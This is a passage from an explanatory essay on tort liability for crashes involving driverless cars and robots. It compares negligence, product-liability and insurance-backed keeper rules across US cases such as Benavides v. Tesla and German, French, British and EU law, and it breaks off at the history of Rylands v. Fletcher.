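Under the company standard, the family's lawyers would investigate the update. If the company's own simulations had shown the longer delay and it released the software anyway, a jury could well find it negligent, and the old software would have spared the child. If the company had tested the update thoroughly and could not have discovered the delay, the family would lose.

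Under the driver standard, the update is irrelevant. An attentive human driving at 25 miles per hour would have hit the child much harder, so the taxi's braking was not negligent. The family would do better to argue that the taxi was going too fast. If children were playing on the sidewalk, a careful person might have slowed to 15 miles per hour and stopped in time. If the jury agreed, the company would have to pay, no matter how well it had tested its software.

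Abbott's proposal would give the same result, provided the company could first show that its taxis were safer than a reasonable person. If it couldn't, the family would have an ordinary product liability claim.

The family could plead both kinds of negligence, and there seems to be no good reason to make them choose. A legislature that treated the computer as the driver but barred claims about the company's own conduct would leave them worse off if the taxi had been going at a sensible speed.

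### Nilsson v. General Motors

A lawsuit that Courthouse News' *Self-Driving Injury* describes as perhaps the first of its kind relied on something close to a driver standard. On December 7, 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, collided with Oscar Nilsson's motorcycle on Oak Street in San Francisco. Nilsson sued GM in federal court the next month. According to Inside INdiana Business' *Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, his only claim was negligence, and he argued that GM had a duty to operate a car that "obeys the traffic laws and regulations".

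The parties disagreed about the kind of facts that come up in any lane-change accident. Nilsson alleged in his complaint, as quoted by his lawyers at Lemberg Law, that the person in the Bolt told it to move left, and that he rode forward into the space it had left before it "suddenly veered back" and knocked him down. GM told California regulators that the car abandoned the lane change because another vehicle slowed down, and that it was returning to the center of its lane when Nilsson, who had been riding between two lines of traffic, moved over and clipped its side. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that, according to GM, the police found Nilsson at fault, although his lawyer said he received no citation.

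The two sides agreed to settle within about five months, on undisclosed terms. The judge therefore never ruled on whether a car's own driving can amount to negligence by its maker, and the case set no precedent. But it suggests that a victim can describe a crash like this in ordinary traffic-law terms without analyzing the software.

### Is a human the right benchmark?

A human benchmark may be too lenient once machines can do things that people can't. Marchant (2020) describes the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in the dark in Tempe, Arizona. The car's lidar, a laser sensor that works much better in the dark than human eyes, reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash. That was enough time to stop, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking and the operator was watching a television show. A human driver relying on headlights might have hit her without being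 negligent, so a strict comparison with such a driver might also excuse the car's failure to use what its sensors had detected. The company standard works better here because a jury can consider Uber's decision to disable the automatic braking.

Fault rules can also let a company avoid liability when its machine contributes to crashes without being legally to blame. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a robotaxi fleet that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human drivers, perhaps because the taxis brake for no visible reason. The law usually blames the driver behind, so the company might never pay for these crashes.

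To address the leniency problem, Abbott proposes raising the standard over time. Once computers are safer than people and can practically replace them, juries would compare human drivers with a reasonable computer. Later they would hold computers to that standard too. The robotaxi that hit the child would then be negligent if other robotaxis would have stopped. Abbott expects human drivers to become almost strictly liable, because even their best efforts would often fall short. But it is hard to say which computer should count as reasonable. If the standard is the best computer available, every other company would be liable for accidents that only the leader could have avoided. Using the average computer instead would let a mediocre fleet escape liability for accidents that better software would have prevented.

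The human benchmark can also be too harsh, because machines sometimes make mistakes that people rarely make. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance and are negligent in 50 of those cases. A robotaxi fleet covering the same distance injures 60 people, each through an error that an attentive person would have avoided, such as misreading a stop sign with a sticker on it. The company would pay for 60 injuries and the human drivers for 50, although the fleet hurt 40 fewer people.

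Koopman and Widen do not think this should excuse the company. They point out that courts do not excuse a driver with a good record for running a red light, and that saving 1,000 lives does not earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". This seems fair to the person in the crosswalk, who gains nothing from the fleet's average. It is less reassuring to a company deciding whether to replace human drivers with safer machines. But strict liability would be no easier on the company, since it would pay for all 60 injuries under that rule too.

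Abbott's proposal avoids some of this harshness only if the company can prove that its machines are safer than a reasonable person, which is difficult. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A fleet that drives in good weather on city streets could look much safer than the average driver because of where and when it drives. The parties would also have to decide whether to include drunk drivers in the comparison, and whether miles driven before a software update still count after it.

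### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements and is the institution most likely to influence how American judges handle these questions, approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. Its aim, according to the Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, is to find principles "grounded in existing common-law tort doctrines" for deciding who is responsible when AI causes harm. The project focuses on bodily injury and property damage, according to the ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, so it should cover accidents with robots and driverless cars. The Institute chose to write Principles rather than a Restatement because there are not yet enough court decisions on AI to restate.

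The law professors Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan are leading the drafting. Both have criticized broad strict liability for AI in their own work, though the Institute's members may not adopt their views. Their advisers include judges, academics and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a May 2026 interview, which the law firm Ballard Spahr summarized in *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld described the task as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". The interview covered companies' duties to test and monitor, and whether AI is a product or a service.

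The American Law Institute is still drafting the project. Members did not vote on a draft of it at their annual meeting in May 2026 (*ALI Reporter*, 2026), and the advisers met on June 26 to discuss a new one. Ballard Spahr expects courts to face these questions long before the Institute publishes a final volume.

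## The case for product liability

The interview with Geistfeld raised the question of whether AI is a product. Supporters of product liability think a driverless car or delivery robot clearly is one, including its software, and that its maker should pay when a defect in it injures someone. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers this one of the most promising approaches to AI harm because it focuses on defects in the AI products themselves. The victim does not have to prove that an engineer was careless, and the maker can correct every copy of the software at once. A maker whose machine had no defect owes nothing, and supporters think liability should end there.

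### How the tests work on driving software

Suppose a company sells a driverless car in January. In July its engineers discover that the software is slow to recognize people who are kneeling, and they write a fix. The company tests the fix through August and sends it to every car on September 1. On August 10, one of the cars is traveling at 30 miles per hour on a dark street when it hits a cyclist who is kneeling to repair her chain. The old software recognized her at 40 feet, and the car was still doing about 23 miles per hour when it reached her. The new software would have recognized her at 120 feet, and the car needs only about 65 feet to stop. (The figures are invented and assume a half-second delay before braking.)

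The update would clearly have prevented the crash, but that does not prove that the car was defective. Where the law requires a reasonable alternative design, the cyclist would point to the update. The company would reply that courts usually judge a design as of the date of sale. A Florida statute, for example, requires juries to consider what was technically possible when the maker built the product, not when the injury happened. The cyclist would therefore need an expert to testify that the company could have written better recognition software by January, perhaps because a rival already had it. The jury would also consider whether the change might make the car less safe in other ways, since a car that is quicker to see kneeling people may also brake for trash bags and cause rear-end collisions.

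In federal courts and most state courts, a plaintiff cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, although she can use it to show that a fix was feasible if the company denies this. The September release therefore helps her less than the engineers' test results from July, which date from before the crash.

If nobody could have written the fix in January, her real complaint is that the company kept the cars on the road after it knew about the flaw, which is closer to negligence. Many American courts require makers to warn of dangers they discover after a sale, but courts have been reluctant to require repairs. That reluctance made more sense when each machine had to go back to a workshop than it does for a car that downloads new software overnight.

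The consumer expectation test would be easier for her. In Florida it covers any use the maker could reasonably foresee, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Jurors do not need an engineer to tell them that a car should not run into a person kneeling in plain view. The test is less helpful when every option was dangerous, as when a car must either brake hard in front of a truck or swerve toward a parked car, because ordinary people have no settled expectation about what the car should do.

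A claim for failure to warn would probably not help the cyclist. A warning works by changing what someone does, and a passenger in the back seat can do nothing about a person the car has not detected. The cyclist might have a claim if the company failed to tell owners not to use the car on unlit streets and the owner would have obeyed that warning. In most accidents with driverless machines, though, a better warning would not have changed what anyone did.

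### Geistfeld's safe harbor

In 2017 Geistfeld proposed a way for makers to settle most of these questions in advance. He reasoned that a single operating system drives the whole fleet, so a court can judge it by the fleet's record and leave aside the details of any one crash. His proposal has three parts:

1. Before selling the cars, the maker tests them and shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It has then met its duty to program the cars to drive reasonably safely.
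2. Insurers use the same data to set an annual premium for the car, and the maker discloses the premium to buyers. This serves as the warning about the risk that remains.
3. The federal road safety agency turns both requirements into regulations. Compliance would satisfy the makers' duties under most states' tort law and would displace contrary claims in the other states.

Makers would still be liable for harm caused by broken hardware, programming errors and, with some qualification, hacking. They would also be liable for harm caused by cars that protect their occupants at the expense of bystanders.

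Suppose the car that injured the cyclist belongs to a fleet that injures 45 people over a distance in which conventional vehicles injure 100. The fleet passes the test, so her claim depends on whether the slow recognition was a programming error, for which the maker is strictly liable, or a limit of a system working properly, for which it owes nothing. The two are hard to tell apart when the software learned to recognize people from examples and nobody wrote the rule that failed. Disclosing the premium does not help her either, because she did not buy the car.

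The testing requirement may also be harder to meet than it looks. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To be 95% confident that a fleet's death rate was no more than half of that, the fleet would have to drive roughly 500 million miles without a death. Makers would have to rely mainly on injury data, since injuries are much more common, or on simulation. Still, unlike ordinary defect law, the proposal lets makers know before the first sale roughly what a court will expect of them.

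### Does the law need to change?

Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, argues that product liability law does not need to change fundamentally. He rejects both no-fault schemes, which would compensate more victims, and immunity for manufacturers, which is meant to encourage innovation. In his view, existing law already divides the cost of injuries fairly and has not unduly held back robotics. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* likewise concludes that, with a few narrow exceptions, existing law is well equipped to handle accidents involving driverless cars and that broad new liability statutes are unnecessary.

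Hubbard writes that designers have kept robots safe largely by fencing them off, making them stop when a person comes near, or leaving a human in charge. These precautions work, but they prevent robots from doing much of the work that would make them useful. A test that weighs risk against benefit seems well suited to this problem, because it allows a robot to work among people when the benefits justify some danger. But Hubbard notes that suits over industrial robots have had little success. A supporter of strict liability could take this as evidence that existing law saves makers money by leaving injured people uncompensated. Hubbard was writing before driverless taxis carried the public, so his evidence comes from older machines.

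Abraham and Sharkey favor different rules for different uses of AI. They think product liability would usually be unworkable as a single rule for all AI, and they have the same objection to blanket negligence and to the kind of immunity that websites have for what their users post. They are less worried than many scholars about AI being a "black box" whose workings nobody can inspect. Courts can judge whether a design was unreasonably dangerous by what the machine did, without reconstructing its reasoning or finding a state of mind. In the cyclist's case, the jury could compare the distances at which the two versions of the software recognized her, without knowing why the old one was slow. On this view, product liability can be the right rule for cars even if it suits chatbots badly.

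### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known trial over driving software is the Florida suit in which Judge Bloom threw out the manufacturing claim. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, above the 45 that Autopilot's cruise control allowed on that road. While he was reaching down for a phone he had dropped, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tesla had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded an alert.

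Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes this as the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Autopilot had three design defects:

- Drivers could switch it on where Tesla had not designed it to work. The owner's manual limited its steering feature to highways and other limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on a two-lane county road. General Motors already blocked its own system outside suitable roads.
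- It did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot.
- It did not brake for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. McGee had never read the manual, which would normally defeat such a claim in Florida. Judge Bloom let the claim go to the jury because Tesla supplied the manual only on the car's touchscreen, where an expert for the plaintiffs said the warnings were hard to find. Messages on the display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death. She also thought a jury could find that the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's public statements had led ordinary drivers to expect too much.

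The plaintiffs had argued that mistakes in developing AI might count as manufacturing defects, which would have spared them the debate over alternative designs. The judge rejected the argument because they had no evidence that the Autopilot system in McGee's car differed from the design Tesla intended.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had settled separately, and 33% on Tesla. Tesla (2025) blames McGee alone, and argued in its request for a new trial that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the full compensatory awards, and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share.

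| Award | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |

The jury also heard about a long fight over the car's data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a record of the collision to Tesla's servers moments after the crash. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the record. In 2024 a hacker working with the plaintiffs' lawyers found it in a copy of the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla later said in court that the record had been on its servers all along.

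The record showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away, a little under two seconds before impact at that speed. Tesla's lawyer told the jury this proved that McGee could have reacted in time. The plaintiffs replied that the car could have warned him. Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering it. Tesla says the whole issue was irrelevant and inflamed the jury. The plaintiffs were also lucky that the police had kept the computer for five years.

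Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety feature and not others, and that this will discourage companies from adding any. That would be a serious concern if juries faulted every product that lacked the newest technology, but the plaintiffs' first theory was that Tesla was at fault for letting drivers use a feature where its own manual told them not to.

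The punitive damages may be more vulnerable. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in a suit over the death of another Autopilot user, Jeremy Banner, because the system was state of the art and complied with industry standards. Judge Bloom declined to follow that ruling. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. Three times Tesla's share of that award is about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

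### The settlements, and how far the case reaches

Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). It settled the Banner suit days before the Florida trial began, according to Sri's *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit* (2026), and it has settled a series of similar suits since the verdict. FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss* describes the first two, one over a teenager's death and the other over a December 2019 crash that killed two people. In June 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a pedestrian's death in a crash involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving system, according to Electrek.

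The most recent settlement, in September 2026, was over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck on a California freeway in 2023. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* explains that the judge had ruled the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", so a jury would probably have heard about Elon Musk's promises. Electrek had already counted six settlements since the verdict, and reported that Tesla turned down a $60 million offer before the Florida trial. These settlements pay families sooner but leave no rulings for other courts to follow.

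Even a firm ruling from the Eleventh Circuit would be only a partial guide to driverless cars. Much of the Florida trial concerned whether McGee trusted the car too much, whether it should have watched him more closely, and whether he understood the warnings. Those questions don't arise when a car has no driver. The question of where a system may operate still applies, because driverless cars also have limits on the roads and weather they can handle.

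Without a driver like McGee to take two thirds of the blame, a company that lost the same case could owe all $129 million in compensatory damages, compared with Tesla's $42.6 million share. But the plaintiffs would have to show that the driving itself was defective, and could not argue that the system lulled a person into inattention.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) still requires a defect but makes that requirement easier to meet. It applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover products already on the market by then.

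The new directive treats software as a product, whether it comes built into a machine or over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. If a delivery robot learns to take shortcuts across crowded sidewalks, its maker cannot defend itself simply by saying that the robot behaved well when it left the factory.

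The maker remains responsible for as long as it controls the software, including through updates. This would help the kneeling cyclist, because the lack of a necessary safety update can make a car defective. Under the directive, the later release of a better version would not be enough to prove a defect. But she could argue that by August a car that failed to detect kneeling people was no longer as safe as the public was entitled to expect.

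A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

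If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. American plaintiffs already have broad rights to see a company's documents, so the disclosure rule will matter most in European countries that give plaintiffs few such rights. The rule's penalty is also stronger than the one Tesla received, because a company that withholds crash data risks losing on the question of defect, not just paying costs.

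A company can still escape liability by showing that the law required the defective feature, or that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, unless it arose from software the company still controlled. The most important defense covers flaws that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. Someone injured by such a flaw could recover nothing, whereas under true strict liability the company would pay.

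Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law consistently with the directive as far as they can.

### Bills in Congress

The closest American counterpart is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. States could keep stronger protections. The bill would change little for someone hit by a car sold by a manufacturer, because courts already treat cars as products. It could matter more when a company sells only rides or deliveries and argues that it supplies a service. The bill has not become law and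 will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

Federal law on autonomous vehicles could instead take claims away. Congress considered two bills in early 2018 but passed neither. Both had saving clauses that would have kept future federal rules from overriding common-law injury claims, according to the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group. Representative Bob Latta's SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 has reopened the question of how much power the states should keep over these vehicles.

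A saving clause does not guarantee that common-law claims will survive federal regulation. The federal vehicle safety law already has one, under which complying with a safety standard does not excuse a carmaker from common-law liability. But the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that a person injured in a car without an airbag could not sue over its absence, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety equipment. In 2011 the Court allowed a similar claim over a missing shoulder belt, because giving carmakers a choice of belt had not been an important aim of the regulation. If regulators wrote a rule like Geistfeld's and made clear that passing the test was meant to be enough, they could displace many design claims even if Congress kept the saving clause.

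## The case for strict liability on the keeper, backed by insurance

Under the fourth position, an injured person claims on the keeper's compulsory insurance instead of having to claim against the manufacturer, as they would under product liability. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Several European countries have long handled ordinary car accidents in roughly this way, so supporters can point to a working system.

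### One crash in three steps

Suppose Anna, who lives in Munich, owns a driverless car. While she is at work, the car turns across a bicycle lane and hits Ben, who is riding at dusk without lights. His losses come to €200,000. (The case is invented.)

1. Ben claims from Anna's insurer. He has to show that the car injured him while it was operating, and how much he lost. He needs no evidence about the software or about anything Anna did.
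2. The insurer pays. It can argue that Ben was partly to blame, and if a court assigns him a quarter of the responsibility, it pays €150,000.
3. The insurer claims the €150,000 from the manufacturer. For this it has to prove that a defect caused the crash, as Ben would have had to in a product liability case.

If the insurer wins at the third step, the manufacturer bears the loss. If it loses or never tries, the money comes from the premiums that Anna and other customers pay. Keepers therefore bear the losses that insurers don't recover, whereas strict liability for the companies would put those losses on the manufacturer even if the car had no defect. Ben receives the same amount either way. Where one company builds and runs its own fleet, as Starship does, that company is also the keeper, so the two rules give much the same result.

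### Germany

Germany's traffic liability statute dates from 1909, and lawmakers added rules on automated driving to it in 2017 (Magnus, 2020). A further law allows driverless cars in approved areas (Library of Congress, 2021). A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the car off from outside, and the keeper has to insure that person's liability too.

The keeper need not be the owner. German courts look for whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and has the control over it that such use requires, so a person who leases a car for three years is usually its keeper. Under section 7 of the *Road Traffic Act*, the keeper must compensate anyone whom the vehicle injures while in operation. The main defenses are narrow:

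- Force majeure excuses the keeper, but German courts reserve it for extraordinary events from outside, such as a landslide. A software failure would not qualify.
- The victim's own fault reduces the payment, as it did for Ben. Children under ten generally bear no such responsibility in accidents with cars.
- Between two vehicles, a keeper can escape by proving that the accident was unavoidable, unless a defect or malfunction in the vehicle caused it.

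The Act also caps the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries, normally at €5 million per accident. Lawmakers doubled the cap to €10 million for automated and autonomous driving. If the claims exceed the cap, each victim's payment shrinks in proportion. For example, if a driverless car ran into a bus stop and caused €16 million of injuries, each victim would receive 62.5% of their loss and would have to prove fault or a defect under the ordinary law to recover the rest.

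German law also makes it easier for injured people to get evidence. Under the current *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Road Traffic Act), the keeper of an autonomous vehicle must store data whenever there is an accident or a near miss, including the vehicle's position, speed, software version and any commands it received from outside. An injured person can demand the data if they need it for a claim. The plaintiffs in the Florida Tesla case, by comparison, needed a hacker to find the record of their crash.

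Sidewalk robots fit the Act less well. Section 8 exempts vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 kilometers per hour, so their victims have to prove fault. The exemption does not apply to a vehicle that is driving itself if it meets the Act's technical definition of an autonomous vehicle, but lawmakers wrote that definition with road vehicles in mind. Someone like Trudy Perez, hit by a delivery robot outside the definition, might be no better off in Munich than in Arizona.

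Germany has just narrowed the exemption for another slow machine, the e-scooter. Insured e-scooters rose from 180,000 in 2020 to 990,000 in 2023, and rental scooters caused about 40% of the damage to third parties although they made up about a fifth of the total. Victims often could not find out who had been riding. In the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), the government argues that rental companies should carry the risk because they take most of the profit. It expects that they would then add scooters only where the benefit exceeds the extra accident costs. The upper house let the law pass on September 25, 2026, and it takes effect at the start of the quarter after its official publication (Hesse, *Bundesrat beschließt neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter*, 2026). Both arguments would also apply to a company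 with a fleet of delivery robots, but the new law covers only e-scooters and similar small electric vehicles.

### France

French law protects people outside the car more strongly than German law does. The law of July 5, 1985, often called the Badinter law, covers accidents in which a motor vehicle was "involved", even if it did not cause them. The driver or keeper cannot use force majeure or the act of a third party as a defense, so a keeper probably could not avoid liability by blaming a hacker.

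Injured pedestrians, cyclists and passengers recover in full unless their own inexcusable fault was the only cause of the accident. French courts very rarely find such a fault, and riding without lights would almost certainly not count as one, so Ben would receive the whole €200,000. Victims who are under 16, over 70 or severely disabled recover unless they deliberately sought the harm. Drivers' own fault, however, can reduce or remove their compensation. When a car drives itself, courts will have to decide whether the person who started the trip counts as its driver.

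The insurer must make an injured victim an offer within eight months of the accident, and the law does not cap the driver's or keeper's liability for injuries. French courts have applied the law to a ride-on lawnmower, so it would probably also cover a delivery robot.

### Britain

Britain has no general strict liability for car keepers. An injured person ordinarily has to prove that a driver was negligent, which would leave a gap once cars drive themselves. Parliament filled that gap with the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, which took effect in April 2021. The Act does not extend to Northern Ireland, as Goudkamp notes in a chapter on it.

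Part 1 of the Act, on *Automated vehicles*, makes the insurer directly liable when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place. Anyone who suffers damage can claim, including the insured person, so Anna could claim on her own policy if her car crashed with her inside. In Germany she generally could not, because she is the keeper and cannot owe compensation to herself. If the law exempts a vehicle from compulsory insurance, as it does for some public bodies' vehicles, the owner is liable instead.

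The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was also negligent. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if their carelessness in letting it drive itself was the sole cause of the accident. It can also refuse to pay an insured owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, if the policy allows this. Once the insurer has settled with the victim, section 5 lets it claim from anyone else liable to that victim, such as the manufacturer.

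The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this arrangement and adds safety regulation. A company must answer to the regulator for how each authorized vehicle drives, and firms running trips with nobody in charge on board will need a license. Vehicles must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver.

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation. Permits for driverless passenger services became available on May 15, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), but the rules on authorization still depend on further regulations. The Department for Transport expects full implementation from the second half of 2027. London's first robotaxi service did not use the new permits. Its cars have ordinary private hire licenses, which require a human driver (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). The insurer's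 duty under the 2018 Act applies only when nobody needs to monitor the car, so a pedestrian hit by one of these taxis would probably still have to prove negligence.

| | Germany | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Keeper | Driver or keeper | Insurer of the self-driving vehicle |
| Effect of a cyclist's ordinary carelessness | Reduces payment | None | Reduces payment |
| Ceiling for injuries | €10 million per accident | None | None |
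| Owner hurt in their own driverless car | Generally no claim on own liability policy | Unsettled | Insurer usually pays |

### The European Union's attempts at an operator rule

European institutions have tried to extend this approach from cars to AI in general. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended strict liability for technologies that operate in public spaces and can cause significant harm, such as vehicles and drones. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, quote the group's finding that tracing how an AI system reached a result "may be difficult, very time-consuming and expensive".

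The group would have made the "operator" liable, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from running the machine. It recognized that two parties might qualify, a user who decides when the machine runs and a company that keeps supplying its software and support. The one with more control over the risk would be liable. For a car like Anna's, that could well be the manufacturer, which would bring the rule close to strict liability for the companies.

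In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation along these lines. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable and required to carry insurance, while operators of other AI systems could have avoided liability by showing they were not at fault. But the proposal would have capped compensation for death and injury at €2 million, a fifth of Germany's ceiling for self-driving cars.

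The Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which kept the requirement of fault but made it easier to obtain evidence and to link the fault to the harm. It abandoned the proposal in 2025. According to Jones Day's *Who's Liable When AI Takes The Wheel* (2025), a July 2025 study for Parliament found the concept of a defect poorly suited to fully self-driving cars, whose failures often come from weak performance or opaque data. The study recommended strict liability for a single operator, ideally the business that controls the driving system and earns money from it. It also warned that without a common rule, national laws such as Germany's and Italy's would increasingly differ. Only the Commission, not Parliament, can introduce such a law. For now, the Union's main reform is the new Product Liability Directive, which still requires a defect.

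### Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation, the model for Abraham and Rabin's fund, already covers many of the people robots injure in the United States. If a robot arm crushes a warehouse employee's hand, workers' compensation pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages, commonly about two thirds up to a state maximum, but nothing for pain and suffering. Most states let the employee sue the employer only for deliberate harm.

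The employee can still sue the robot's manufacturer for negligence or a defect. In 1979 a robot's arm struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. In 1983 a jury awarded his family $10 million against the robot's maker, a division of Litton Industries. When such a suit succeeds, the employer's insurer can usually recover what it has paid.

An employee whose employer built the robot is in a weaker position. The bar on suing the employer generally covers claims about the robot's design too, although some states make exceptions. As companies develop robots for their own warehouses, more workers may have no manufacturer they can sue.

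In Britain, compulsory motor insurance does not normally have to cover employees injured in the course of their work, because employers insure them separately. Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* explains that this exception does not apply to automated vehicles. A courier hit on the road by their employer's driverless van could therefore claim on the van's policy.

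### Why supporters like it, and what could go wrong

The model's main attraction is that victims know whom to claim from and can expect payment without a trial over software. They can find the insurer from a license plate, whereas it may take months to learn which of several firms wrote the code that failed. There will still be disputes over how badly someone was hurt or whether they stepped out without looking, but an insurer that already handles thousands of such claims can settle most of them out of court.

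Critics object that a private keeper is the wrong person to hold liable. Anna can install updates, have the sensors serviced and leave the car at home in a snowstorm, but she cannot improve how well it recognizes cyclists. Supporters reply that insurers can charge more for models that crash more often, which gives buyers a reason to choose safer models and manufacturers a reason to build them. This seems plausible for popular models with a long claims record, but it would work less well for a household robot that has sold a few hundred units, because an insurer could not tell whether its accidents were due to a dangerous design or to chance. Making the developer liable as the operator, as suggested in the 2025 study, would avoid this problem.

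The other way to put pressure on the manufacturer is the third step of Ben's case, the insurer's claim for compensation, but insurers may often skip it. Suppose Anna's insurer has a 40% chance of proving a defect and would have to spend €70,000 on experts and lawyers. It would recover €60,000 on average, so it would do better to drop the claim, and the manufacturer would pay nothing even if the car was defective.

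An insurer can improve these odds in a way Ben could not. If 50 of its cases involve the same model turning across a bicycle lane, one expert investigation could support all of them. The new European directive also lets an insurer that takes over a victim's claim use the directive's rules on evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* points out that an insurer would need vehicle data to show who was responsible, but that Britain's 2018 Act does not deal with recording or obtaining it. The government asked for views on data collection under the 2024 Act in a consultation that closed in March 2026.

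Low insurance minimums would be a more basic difficulty for American lawmakers who wanted to copy the model. Some states, including Florida, already make owners liable for other people's driving, but many states require drivers to carry only about $25,000 of cover for each person they injure. The European Union requires at least €1.3 million per victim or €6.45 million per accident. If Ben's accident had happened in one of those American states and Anna had bought only the minimum, he would have had an easy claim, but her policy would have paid only about an eighth of his losses.

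## How courts decided which activities are abnormally dangerous

Germany and France made car keepers strictly liable by statute. American judges can impose strict liability for a new machine without a statute, but usually only if they find that running it is an abnormally dangerous activity. They developed that category case by case, starting from an English decision about a flooded coal mine.

### From a flooded mine to dynamite

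John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill. Disused mine shafts under the site, full of soil and rubbish, connected through old workings with a mine that Thomas Fletcher was digging. As the reservoir filled, the water burst through the shafts and flooded Fletcher's mine. The engineer and contractor had noticed the shafts but had not taken enough care over them. The mill owners knew nothing about the shafts, so Fletcher could not show that they themselves had been negligent.

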